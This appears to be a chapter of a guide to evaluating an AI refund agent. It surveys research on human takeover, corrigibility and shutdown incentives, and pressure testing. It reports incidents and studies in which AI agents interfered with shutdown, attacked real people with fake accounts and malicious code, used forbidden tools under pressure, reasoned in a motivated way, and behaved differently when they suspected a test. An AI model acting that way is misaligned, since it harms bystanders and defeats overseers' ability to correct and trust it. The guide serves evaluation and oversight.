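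The average takeover time in the literature is 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). Even this range leaves out the slowest drivers' times. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which uses data from the meta-analysis behind these figures, explains that each value is the mean for everyone in one experimental condition. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) recorded takeovers in non-urgent situations and found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow ones. They argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026).

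*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane. A driver with the average response time would have taken over more than two seconds too late.

A driver who has just taken over from an automated car may drive poorly at first. Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, report that the effects on driving peak 10 to 20 seconds after a takeover and may take up to a minute to disappear. They found no agreed norm for how much time a driver should get to take over. The refund agent's manager may have a similar problem. The manager's first few decisions after a sudden handover of 80 open cases are probably the worst, so the tester should score those separately.

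The takeover times for drivers don't apply to the shop. A driver hears an alarm and grabs a wheel, whereas the manager may have to work out from a payment display that something is wrong. Takeover times can differ substantially even between simulators and real cars. The shop should therefore time its own staff at their own desks during ordinary shifts.

### Supervisors who stop paying attention

People have little reason to keep watching an agent that hardly ever fails. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants carry out simulated flight tasks while also catching engine failures that an automatic monitoring system missed. After about 20 minutes, participants caught far fewer of these failures if the system's reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they did it well in either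 case. The risk is therefore greater when a supervisor has other work, such as a duty manager who also answers the phone and writes the staff rota.

Making people look at the screen may not be enough to make them intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet when the car failed to avoid an object in its path, 21 of them crashed while looking at the object, probably because they expected the car to avoid it.

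A ten-minute demonstration to an alert manager therefore doesn't test whether managers would notice a failure after weeks of routine supervision. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* has a more useful design, in which two groups of drivers supervised a system over five appointments before it failed. Only one group had encountered the system's limits before then. The shop could let its managers supervise the agent for several weeks, then have a copy of the agent start making dummy payments that look real on the display, and time how long the managers take to notice.

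The drills will also change the response times they measure, because managers who expect a planted fault every fortnight will probably watch more closely than managers who never see one. Search dogs similarly kept working when their handlers planted harmless odours. This is a good reason to run drills, but the measured response times hold only while the drills continue.

### What twenty drivers can show

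Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, car makers have to estimate how well people will cope with a fault before deciding how reliable to make a component. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) is the part that covers hazard analysis. Controllability here means the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a shared vocabulary for automated transport, explains that these people may include passengers and people near the car.

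| Class | Meaning | Share of people who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90% |

Engineers combine this class with the severity of the possible injuries and how often the situation arises, as *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes. The combination sets a safety level from A to D, where D is the strictest, or no special level. For the most severe injuries in the most common situations, C3 leads to level D and C2 to level C. A maker that overestimates how well drivers can control the situation will therefore build the component to a lower standard than it should.

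To support a rating of C2, the industry's code of practice recommends testing 20 drivers, all of whom must cope with the fault. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* gives the reasoning. If only 85% of all drivers could cope, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers would all do so is

$$0.85^{20}\approx0.04$$

If all 20 drivers cope, the result therefore supports the claim that at least 85% of drivers can, which is less than the 90% that defines C2. Showing 90% would take 29 drivers without a failure, and showing the 99% needed for C1 would take 299. The code accepts 85% as sufficient for C2 and describes the test for C1 as too expensive, so makers often rely on expert judgement there. As with the refund agent's trials, a good design can still fail the test. If 95% of drivers can cope, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 won't.

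Comparing averages takes even more people. Westerhuis and colleagues calculate that a test needs at least 156 participants to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation from a safety threshold. The shop would also learn little from an average about the one manager who never finds the stop button, so counting passes and failures suits this purpose better.

The shop has only six duty managers and deputies, so it can test all of them. Each needs several trials at different times of day, because twenty successes by the best manager wouldn't show whether the deputy who works on Sundays would succeed. The 20-person rule is a reasonable minimum for a company that sells the same agent to thousands of shops and can't test every manager.

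### When nobody is watching

The person in a self-driving car may be asleep or may never have learned to drive, and so may be unable to take over. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) therefore expects cars that can drive themselves without constant supervision to rate C3 in general. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the car's own fallback system instead of the driver. For each fault, the tester records how long the car takes to detect it, begin the fallback manoeuvre and reach a safe condition, and where the car stops. The tester must report the success rate with a confidence interval. The tester must also describe the conditions, because a fallback that steers onto the hard shoulder won't work if another vehicle is blocking the shoulder.

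Shinde and colleagues compare what the fallback is designed to do with what tests indicate it can do in each set of conditions. The shop needs the same comparison for nights when no manager is on duty and the payment software is the only controller. The software's designers may intend it to block refunds after 30 seconds without contact. If the database is so busy after Christmas that the block takes three minutes, the shop should either improve the software or not let the agent work unattended that week.

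### Whether the agent has reason to accept correction

All these tests measure how an agent responds when somebody tries to stop it in a sandbox. It may act differently elsewhere if being stopped conflicts with its goal, and some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Even without a survival instinct, an agent that aims only to pay refunds has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't pay them once it is switched off.

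*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In the game, the agent aims to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the refund agent is considering paying everyone whose parcel was on a delayed lorry. The payment is worth +10 to the shop if right and −20 if wrong, and the agent gives it a 60% chance of being right. Acting at once is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the manager never makes mistakes, waiting is worth $0.6\times10=6$, because the manager will allow the payment when it is right and prevent it when it is wrong. The agent therefore gains 6 by leaving the switch alone.

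In general, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $U$ is the value of the action to the person, $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows an action of that value, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the agent's beliefs. If the person never errs, $\Delta$ can't be negative. The person's decision gives the agent free information about which action is better.

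Real managers make mistakes. If the manager makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, and the agent gives the payment a chance $p$ of being right, waiting is worth

$$10p(1-e)-20(1-p)e$$

| Agent's confidence that the payment is right | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an unerring manager | Waiting is better if the manager errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
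| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

An agent that is 95% sure gains by waiting only if the manager errs less than about 9.5% of the time. An agent that is completely sure gains nothing from being open to correction, and loses if the manager might err at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But an agent that overestimates its own judgement would treat the shop's manager like the toddler.

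These results suggest adding stops that look like mistakes to the procedure above, such as one that arrives just before the agent pays a customer who is plainly owed money. If the agent obeys only the stops it agrees with, the manager has much less control than an ordinary test would suggest.

Making an agent less certain only partly solves the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies does less useful work, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Waiting also takes time. At 95% confidence the agent can gain at most 1 point by waiting, so it should act at once if the delay would lose it more than that. Training a language model also doesn't let the developer directly set how uncertain the model is about what people value.

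The game also assumes that the person knows how good the action is. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and showed that when the agent knows things the person doesn't, its best policy sometimes avoids shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. A refund agent that has read every courier record could be in this position. Surprisingly, letting the agent and the person exchange a limited amount of information can make the agent defer less.

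Another weakness is that the person is the agent's only source of information about what is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. Carey (2018) pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that programming errors can also remove the reason to defer. If a mistake in the agent's starting beliefs rules out the possibility that a payment is harmful, the agent learns nothing from the manager's stop. The agent could therefore lose its incentive to defer when it is faulty, which is when people most need to be able to stop it.

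### Interruptions during training

Frequent stops may also teach an agent to avoid whatever tends to come before them. Suppose an agent in training earns 10 points for handling a large claim correctly and 6 for a small one. The manager never interrupts small claims but interrupts half of the large ones, which then earn nothing. An agent that learns from the points it actually receives will value large claims at 5 on average and start avoiding them, although the manager only wanted to check some of them.

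Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, showed that this depends on the learning method. Two standard methods of reinforcement learning estimate the value of an action from the reward $r$ and the value $Q$ of what comes next:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the action that actually follows, $b$ ranges over all possible actions, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to the future. Sarsa counts the interruption as the next action, so it learns a value of 5 in the example (with $\gamma=1$). Q-learning uses the best available next action, so it still learns a value of 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is too after a small change, provided the interruptions leave the agent enough experience to learn from.

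The guarantee covers what interruptions teach the agent, but it doesn't show that an agent capable of planning would leave the switch alone. It also may not hold for language models, which developers usually train with other methods that learn from the model's own recent attempts. A developer who includes stops in training should check whether the agent starts to avoid the kinds of case in which it is stopped.

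### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the broader problem in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent lets its makers correct it or switch it off and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs a broken off switch, or at least reports it, and makes sure any agents it builds are corrigible too.

One approach is to compensate the agent for being stopped. If finishing its work is worth 8 points and being stopped is worth nothing, the agent gains by preventing the stop. With compensation of 10 points, it gains by provoking a stop, perhaps by frightening the manager. With exactly 8 points it is indifferent, which is about the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve. But an indifferent agent has no reason to repair the stop switch, and it has a slight reason to let the switch break if maintaining it takes any effort.

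Several proposals since 2024 try to improve on earlier approaches. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), suggest giving an agent the final goal of being shut down, which it can achieve by first doing something useful. A dangerous agent would then tend to switch itself off. They discuss the main objection, which is that the agent might threaten or cause harm so that people shut it down sooner.

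Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. A refund agent designed this way would prefer an hour of good work to an hour of bad work, but would have no preference between one hour and two, so it wouldn't sacrifice any quality of work to delay a stop. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly like this, but those agents are far simpler than a language model with tools. A drawback of the proposal is that an agent that won't sacrifice anything to avoid a deliberate stop may also make little effort to avoid an accidental one.

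In *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), Harms proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal, arguing that any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. Such an agent would have no values of its own to stop it from helping a dishonest manager. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the task as a goal but ranks it below deference, access to the off switch, honesty and avoiding large side effects. Nayebi proves a limit on the chance of a violation, but the limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned each of these values, which is difficult to measure in a trained model.

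Anthropic's constitution already uses a compromise, letting Claude refuse work but not resist being stopped. Testers should score refusals and resistance separately, because a manager is still in control when an agent declines to issue a refund, but not when it keeps issuing refunds after the manager tells it to stop.

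## Testing an agent under pressure and in realistic conditions

A pressure test checks whether an agent keeps to its rules when the tester adds deadlines, repeated failure, conflicting orders or threats to the agent's goal. In the stop tests, nothing goes wrong for the refund agent until the tester interferes. On a bad day in December, however, the order database might keep failing while 300 customers wait and a manager writes every ten minutes to ask why. Police dogs take a gunfire test for the same reason, since a dog that obeys in a quiet yard may not obey in a fight.

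### What stress means without a body

Pressure can affect a language model only through its input, such as an error code, an impatient message or a note that a newer agent will replace it tomorrow. Unlike an animal or a person, the model has no hormones or muscles for fear or fatigue to act on, and its weights normally stay the same while it works.

This makes pressure easy to create. A tester can add a ten-minute deadline by writing one sentence, although the deadline isn't binding unless software enforces it. The tester can also run the same stressful scenario a thousand times from an identical starting point. A dog trainer can't do this because the dog remembers earlier sessions.

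A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a very long task exceeds that limit, software replaces the earlier part with a summary, usually written by the model. Engineers call this compaction. If the refund agent's summary of a three-week dispute describes the customer as "the test account", the agent may treat a real person as a fake one from then on.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identifies patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model began to cheat on a test, according to a summary by Stanford's Luo Lab. Because they changed the pattern themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation would be that the pattern affects the model's conduct. Anthropic suggests that teaching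 models not to associate failing software tests with desperation, or strengthening the pattern for calm, could make them less likely to write code that cuts corners.

None of this requires the model to feel anything. The experiments covered only one model, and artificially strengthening a pattern of internal activity may have more effect than an ordinary run of failures would. A shop that rents its model over the internet usually can't see that activity, so it has to test how the model behaves.

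### A forbidden shortcut

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent under pressure will choose a forbidden tool over a safe one. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the agent a job and both tools. The agent is told in its instructions that either tool would finish the job, and what harm the forbidden one would do. The scenarios involve computer security, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources, but all the tools are dummies.

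The safe tool always fails. Its error messages show that the fault is in the system behind it, so the agent knows that trying different inputs won't help. The agent then receives up to twelve messages pushing it to finish, each more urgent than the last and some from increasingly senior people. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out. The researchers ran every scenario with six kinds of pressure: too little time, too little money, too few other resources, the prospect of more power, threats to the agent's survival, and awareness of being evaluated.

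Sehwag and colleagues found that models chose the forbidden tool significantly more often under heavy pressure than under none. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79% of cases under pressure, while OpenAI's o3 was the most resistant of the leading models they highlight. More capable models did not reliably behave better. Every kind of pressure had an effect, but different model families were sensitive to different kinds. A shop that tests its agent only under deadline pressure could therefore miss the kind that affects it most.

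OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool 15.8% of the time when it had an alarming name and 59.3% of the time when it had a harmless-sounding one, although the tool did the same thing and came with the same warnings. The model apparently reacted to the name more than to the consequences. If the refund agent has a tool called "override fraud check", the tester should also run the test with the tool renamed "fast refund".

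These percentages don't estimate how often an agent would break rules in ordinary work, where the safe tool usually works. The agent also has a new chance to use the forbidden tool after each message. If that chance were 5% each time, the agent would use the tool in 46% of runs with twelve messages. Part of the difference between high and low pressure may therefore come from the length of the run. A tester can check this with a second group of runs that have the same number of messages but neutral wording.

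The refund agent needs a version with its own rules. The entries below are invented.

| Pressure | What the tester adds to an ordinary claim | What the agent might do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The claim must close in two minutes, but looking up the order takes three | Pay without checking the order |
| Repeated failure | The payment tool returns six errors in a row | Issue a voucher without permission |
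| Conflicting orders | Someone claiming to be a director waives the receipt rule | Obey a person who isn't the controller |
| Threat to the goal | A note warns that the shop will replace the agent if complaints rise | Pay an angry customer who is owed nothing |
| Very long task | Forty earlier messages, with a mistake in the summary | Repeat the mistake without checking it |

The tester should run each claim twice, once with the pressure and once with neutral messages. If the agent breaks a rule in 1% of neutral runs and 20% of pressured ones, about 40 claims in each group would give the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A rise from 1% to 2% would require about 2,300 claims in each group for the same chance. The agent should also have an honest alternative to breaking the rule, such as passing the claim to staff. The tester should count how often it does this, so that the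 agent can't pass by handing over every awkward claim.

The models in *PropensityBench* date from 2025. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran controlled simulations on newer models from six developers, deliberately looking for serious misconduct. Anthropic also describes a case outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The most detailed figures on current models come from an investigation into another case of misconduct towards a software maintainer, which happened during a government test.

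### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well advanced models can hack. In July 2026 it was using a challenge that required models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It hadn't told them to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

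UK AISI found that an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

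According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI noticed the problem when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. This was in effect an unplanned pressure test, because the task was long, the agent failed repeatedly and a forbidden route seemed open.

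Mythos 5 had referred to the people it attacked as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked them only because it misunderstood, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

### What the replays changed

The researchers took the summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the code. They first removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In one set of runs, the model continued its task while another AI system with no internet access simulated the outside world. In another, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

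After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But clarifications didn't lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, it still went ahead in all 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as going ahead.)

An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 28%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such a ban would normally be in the main instructions, where it might work better than in a summary. Even so, an agent that ignores a ban in about one run in eight needs external limits, as Replit's customer found when the coding agent deleted his database.

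Mythos 5 also reasoned poorly in the replays. It often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, even though the date was correct. The researchers found 15 types of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. The one-sided errors support that description, but the evidence about training is indirect because AISI doesn't know how Anthropic trained the model.

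The most useful result for an assessor is the gap between an agent's answers and its actions. Someone who asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would have got the right answer and been falsely reassured. Sehwag and colleagues also found that models broke safety policies they knew. The refund agent may be able to explain why it shouldn't pay without a receipt and still pay without one on the sixth failed attempt, so the assessor has to watch it handle claims.

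Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven that AISI compared frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

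Replays like these start in the middle of a plan, so they measure whether a model will drop a bad plan, not whether it would have thought of one. Models that dropped the plan typically did not undo the earlier actions against the maintainer. In the shop, an agent that stops making improper payments may likewise leave the earlier ones for staff to discover.

### Eight models in 100 new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also report a broader test with 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts and included an opportunity to attack someone outside the exercise. The researchers ran each challenge two to five times per model. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

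| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
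| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack more often when attacking is easier. It did often continue the attack in the replays, where much of the work was already done. An assessor should therefore record whether an agent kept to its rules and why.

Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low, because the model ran out of reading space in 153 of its 200 runs. The test also had no comparison group without the failed attempts, so it can't show how much the repeated failure contributed.

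Before the July incident, Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted an attack more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Even if Opus 4.8's missing runs explain part of that difference, the earlier tests evidently did little to predict how Mythos 5 would act in a long hacking task. Anthropic later called its conduct in the incident "a severe form of dishonesty".

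XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models did much better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising tests. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute it to training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested.

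### Telling a test from real work

Test recognition is an agent's ability to tell that it is being tested. Gazit's search dogs did something similar when they worked less hard on a path where they had never found explosives. An AI agent has more evidence to use, since it may have read about such tests in training and can check its surroundings for inconsistencies.

A refund agent that suspects it is being tested may behave worse or better than it would in the shop, depending on what it suspects. If it concludes that the customers and money are fake, it may break rules because nobody can get hurt. If it concludes that someone is checking whether it follows the rules, it may follow them more carefully.

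Testers can measure whether a model recognises a test by reading its written reasoning or by asking it afterwards what the task was for. The two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked about the task's purpose, 45% of its answers identified it as a test of conduct. The 45% could be too high because the question itself may prompt the suspicion, though a model can also notice a test without writing that down, so the true rate could be above 2%.

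Models differ just as widely in how often they suspect that their surroundings are fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Astra was right, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. It might have behaved differently on the real internet, although its attacks were not allowed even within the simulation. Most models called the same online services real at one point in a run and simulated at another.

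Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI's researchers read the replays and found that models which suspected their conduct was being tested generally didn't attack. The newer Claude models were more suspicious and attacked less, but they were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognition. The belief that its targets were fake doesn't seem to have been decisive for Mythos 5, which kept attacking in conditions where it would say they were real.

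Suppose the shop's agent gets through 30,000 test claims without a harmful act, but recognises 98.9% of them as tests, the lowest rate that Williams and colleagues found for traditional tests of a GPT-5.2 model. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the other 330 claims are evidence about real work. The results are then compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.9%, or 18 harmful acts a day, instead of one in 10,000. The true rate is probably lower, but the tester can't tell how much lower from these results alone.

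Agents also mistake real situations for simulations. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work. At that rate, the refund agent would raise the idea in about 15 real cases a day. AISI's researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. This is sound advice, since Mythos 5 wrongly said in July that the people involved weren't real.

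### What assessors can do about it

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. In AISI's scenarios, another AI model invented the responses of websites and tools, and a strong agent can notice inconsistencies in these responses. AISI left Astra out of its main replay results for this reason. The refund agent is easier to fool because it works in a small environment. The shop can run its actual order software on a copied database and invent only the bank's replies. But an agent that gets better at spotting fakes may still notice a detail the tester missed, such as 500 customers who all joined on the same day.

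Replaying real use avoids much of this, because the customers' messages are genuine. The tester can take last December's claims and add a deadline or a failed payment, but the additions have to fit the rest of the record. In one of AISI's replays, Mythos 5 detected contradictions in its edited summary. Replays include pressures the shop has never faced only if the tester adds them.

A tester could instead discard the runs in which the agent mentioned a test and look only at the rest. This takes little effort, but it depends on the agent writing down its suspicions. The remaining runs may also be unusual, for example shorter or easier. Reporting results for both groups is safer. Misconduct is evidence against the agent in either group, but good conduct is weaker evidence in its favour when it suspected a test.

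The most realistic test is real work under supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before wider use inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only during monitored use afterwards. It argues that staged release and live monitoring should matter more than tests before release, partly because long tasks are hard to test under pressure in a short time. This argument is strong for agents whose tasks last for days, but weaker for the refund agent, which finishes a case in under a minute and can be tested on thousands in a sandbox first.

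Supervised real work also puts real people at risk, as the July incident showed. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. The shop should have its payment limits in place before it serves its first real customer, and shouldn't loosen them to make a test more realistic.

Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of its earlier incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made the action look legitimate. The shop therefore has another reason to check payments against its own records.

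Searching old records helps to find what monitors missed, but the search has to be wide. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three break-ins to real systems but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further incidents as serious. This is reassuring about obvious break-ins, but less so about misconduct with a plausible excuse, because an AI reviewer might accept the excuse.

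### What an outside reviewer concluded

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has had to judge what conclusions a developer's evidence of this kind supports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues through a chain of claims that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some bad behaviour may appear only in particular situations and be hard to find.

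METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning harmful aims or conduct that a model's developers didn't intend. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

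The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report, on AI that speeds up AI research, this time with extensive access to other private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Because the two reviews cover different subjects, we can't tell from comparing them how much the extra access mattered. Both times, METR accepted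 the developer's overall conclusion but disputed an important part of the case for it.

A judgement based on what models can't yet do needs revisiting whenever they improve. The shop is in a better position because it decides what its agent can do. Its assessor could follow METR by stating separately how much harm the agent could cause, how it behaved and how far to trust the tests. The finding might read: "The payment software limits losses to 5,000 pounds an hour. The agent broke no payment rule in 30,000 test claims, including 5,000 under pressure. It recognised most of them as tests, so this record is weak evidence of how it will treat real customers."

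## Renewing approval when the agent or its surroundings change

An assessor's finding describes the agent as it was on the day of the test. A dog is retested yearly because its skills can fade over months, but a supplier can replace the model inside an AI agent overnight. Repeating every test after every change would be safe but very expensive. Each repeat would involve 30,000 claims, so the shop needs to know which earlier results still apply.

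### Four kinds of change

| Change | What earlier results still support | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The limits in the payment software; how quickly staff respond to an alert | Every test of the agent's own behaviour, including stops and pressure |
| Learning or memory gained in use | How the agent behaves with the memory it had when tested | Tests for harmful payments, pressure and repeated claims, with a copy of the current memory |
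| New tools or permissions | How the agent behaves with the new tool switched off | Stop and withdrawal tests for the tool; pressure tests in which it is a tempting shortcut; the search for missing controls |
| Changed surroundings | How the agent behaves in the conditions already tested | Cases from the new conditions |

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can change while its public name stays the same. For example, it may make up fewer facts but refuse more requests. The shop can check for such changes by giving the agent the same 500 claims every night, using claims that it decided consistently in ten earlier runs. If an update changes the decision on 1% of such claims, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 500 will be decided differently. If it changes only 0.1%, the chance is 39%, although the update could still affect two customers a day.

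Frequent model updates can also prevent a staged release from finishing. The shop's first two stages take 114 days, so if the supplier replaced the model every three months, the agent would never reach 2,000 cases a day. The shop should look for a supplier that promises to keep each version available for at least a year.

A new tool can change how an agent handles familiar kinds of case. An agent that passed its pressure tests when it couldn't issue vouchers may start issuing them once it can, even on claims it used to handle correctly. A change in the environment, such as the rule on compulsory photographs, is easier to overlook because nobody has changed the agent. The earlier test results are still accurate for the kinds of claims they covered, but the shop no longer gets those claims.

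### Agents that get worse by learning

Many agents now save notes, reusable procedures or small programs from past tasks and use them later. The model's weights stay the same, so a business might assume that its approval still holds.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for such self-improvement when it goes wrong. One of the paper's simulations is much like the shop. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and remembered how customers rated it, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure how far safety fell, but the speed of the change is worrying because the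 shop's refund agent handles 60 cases in 43 minutes.

The researchers also gave seven leading models handwritten memories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. On average, the models chose an action that harmed the customer or the business 71.8% of the time, but never did so without the memories. Telling them to treat memories as references, not rules, cut the rate to 51.4%.

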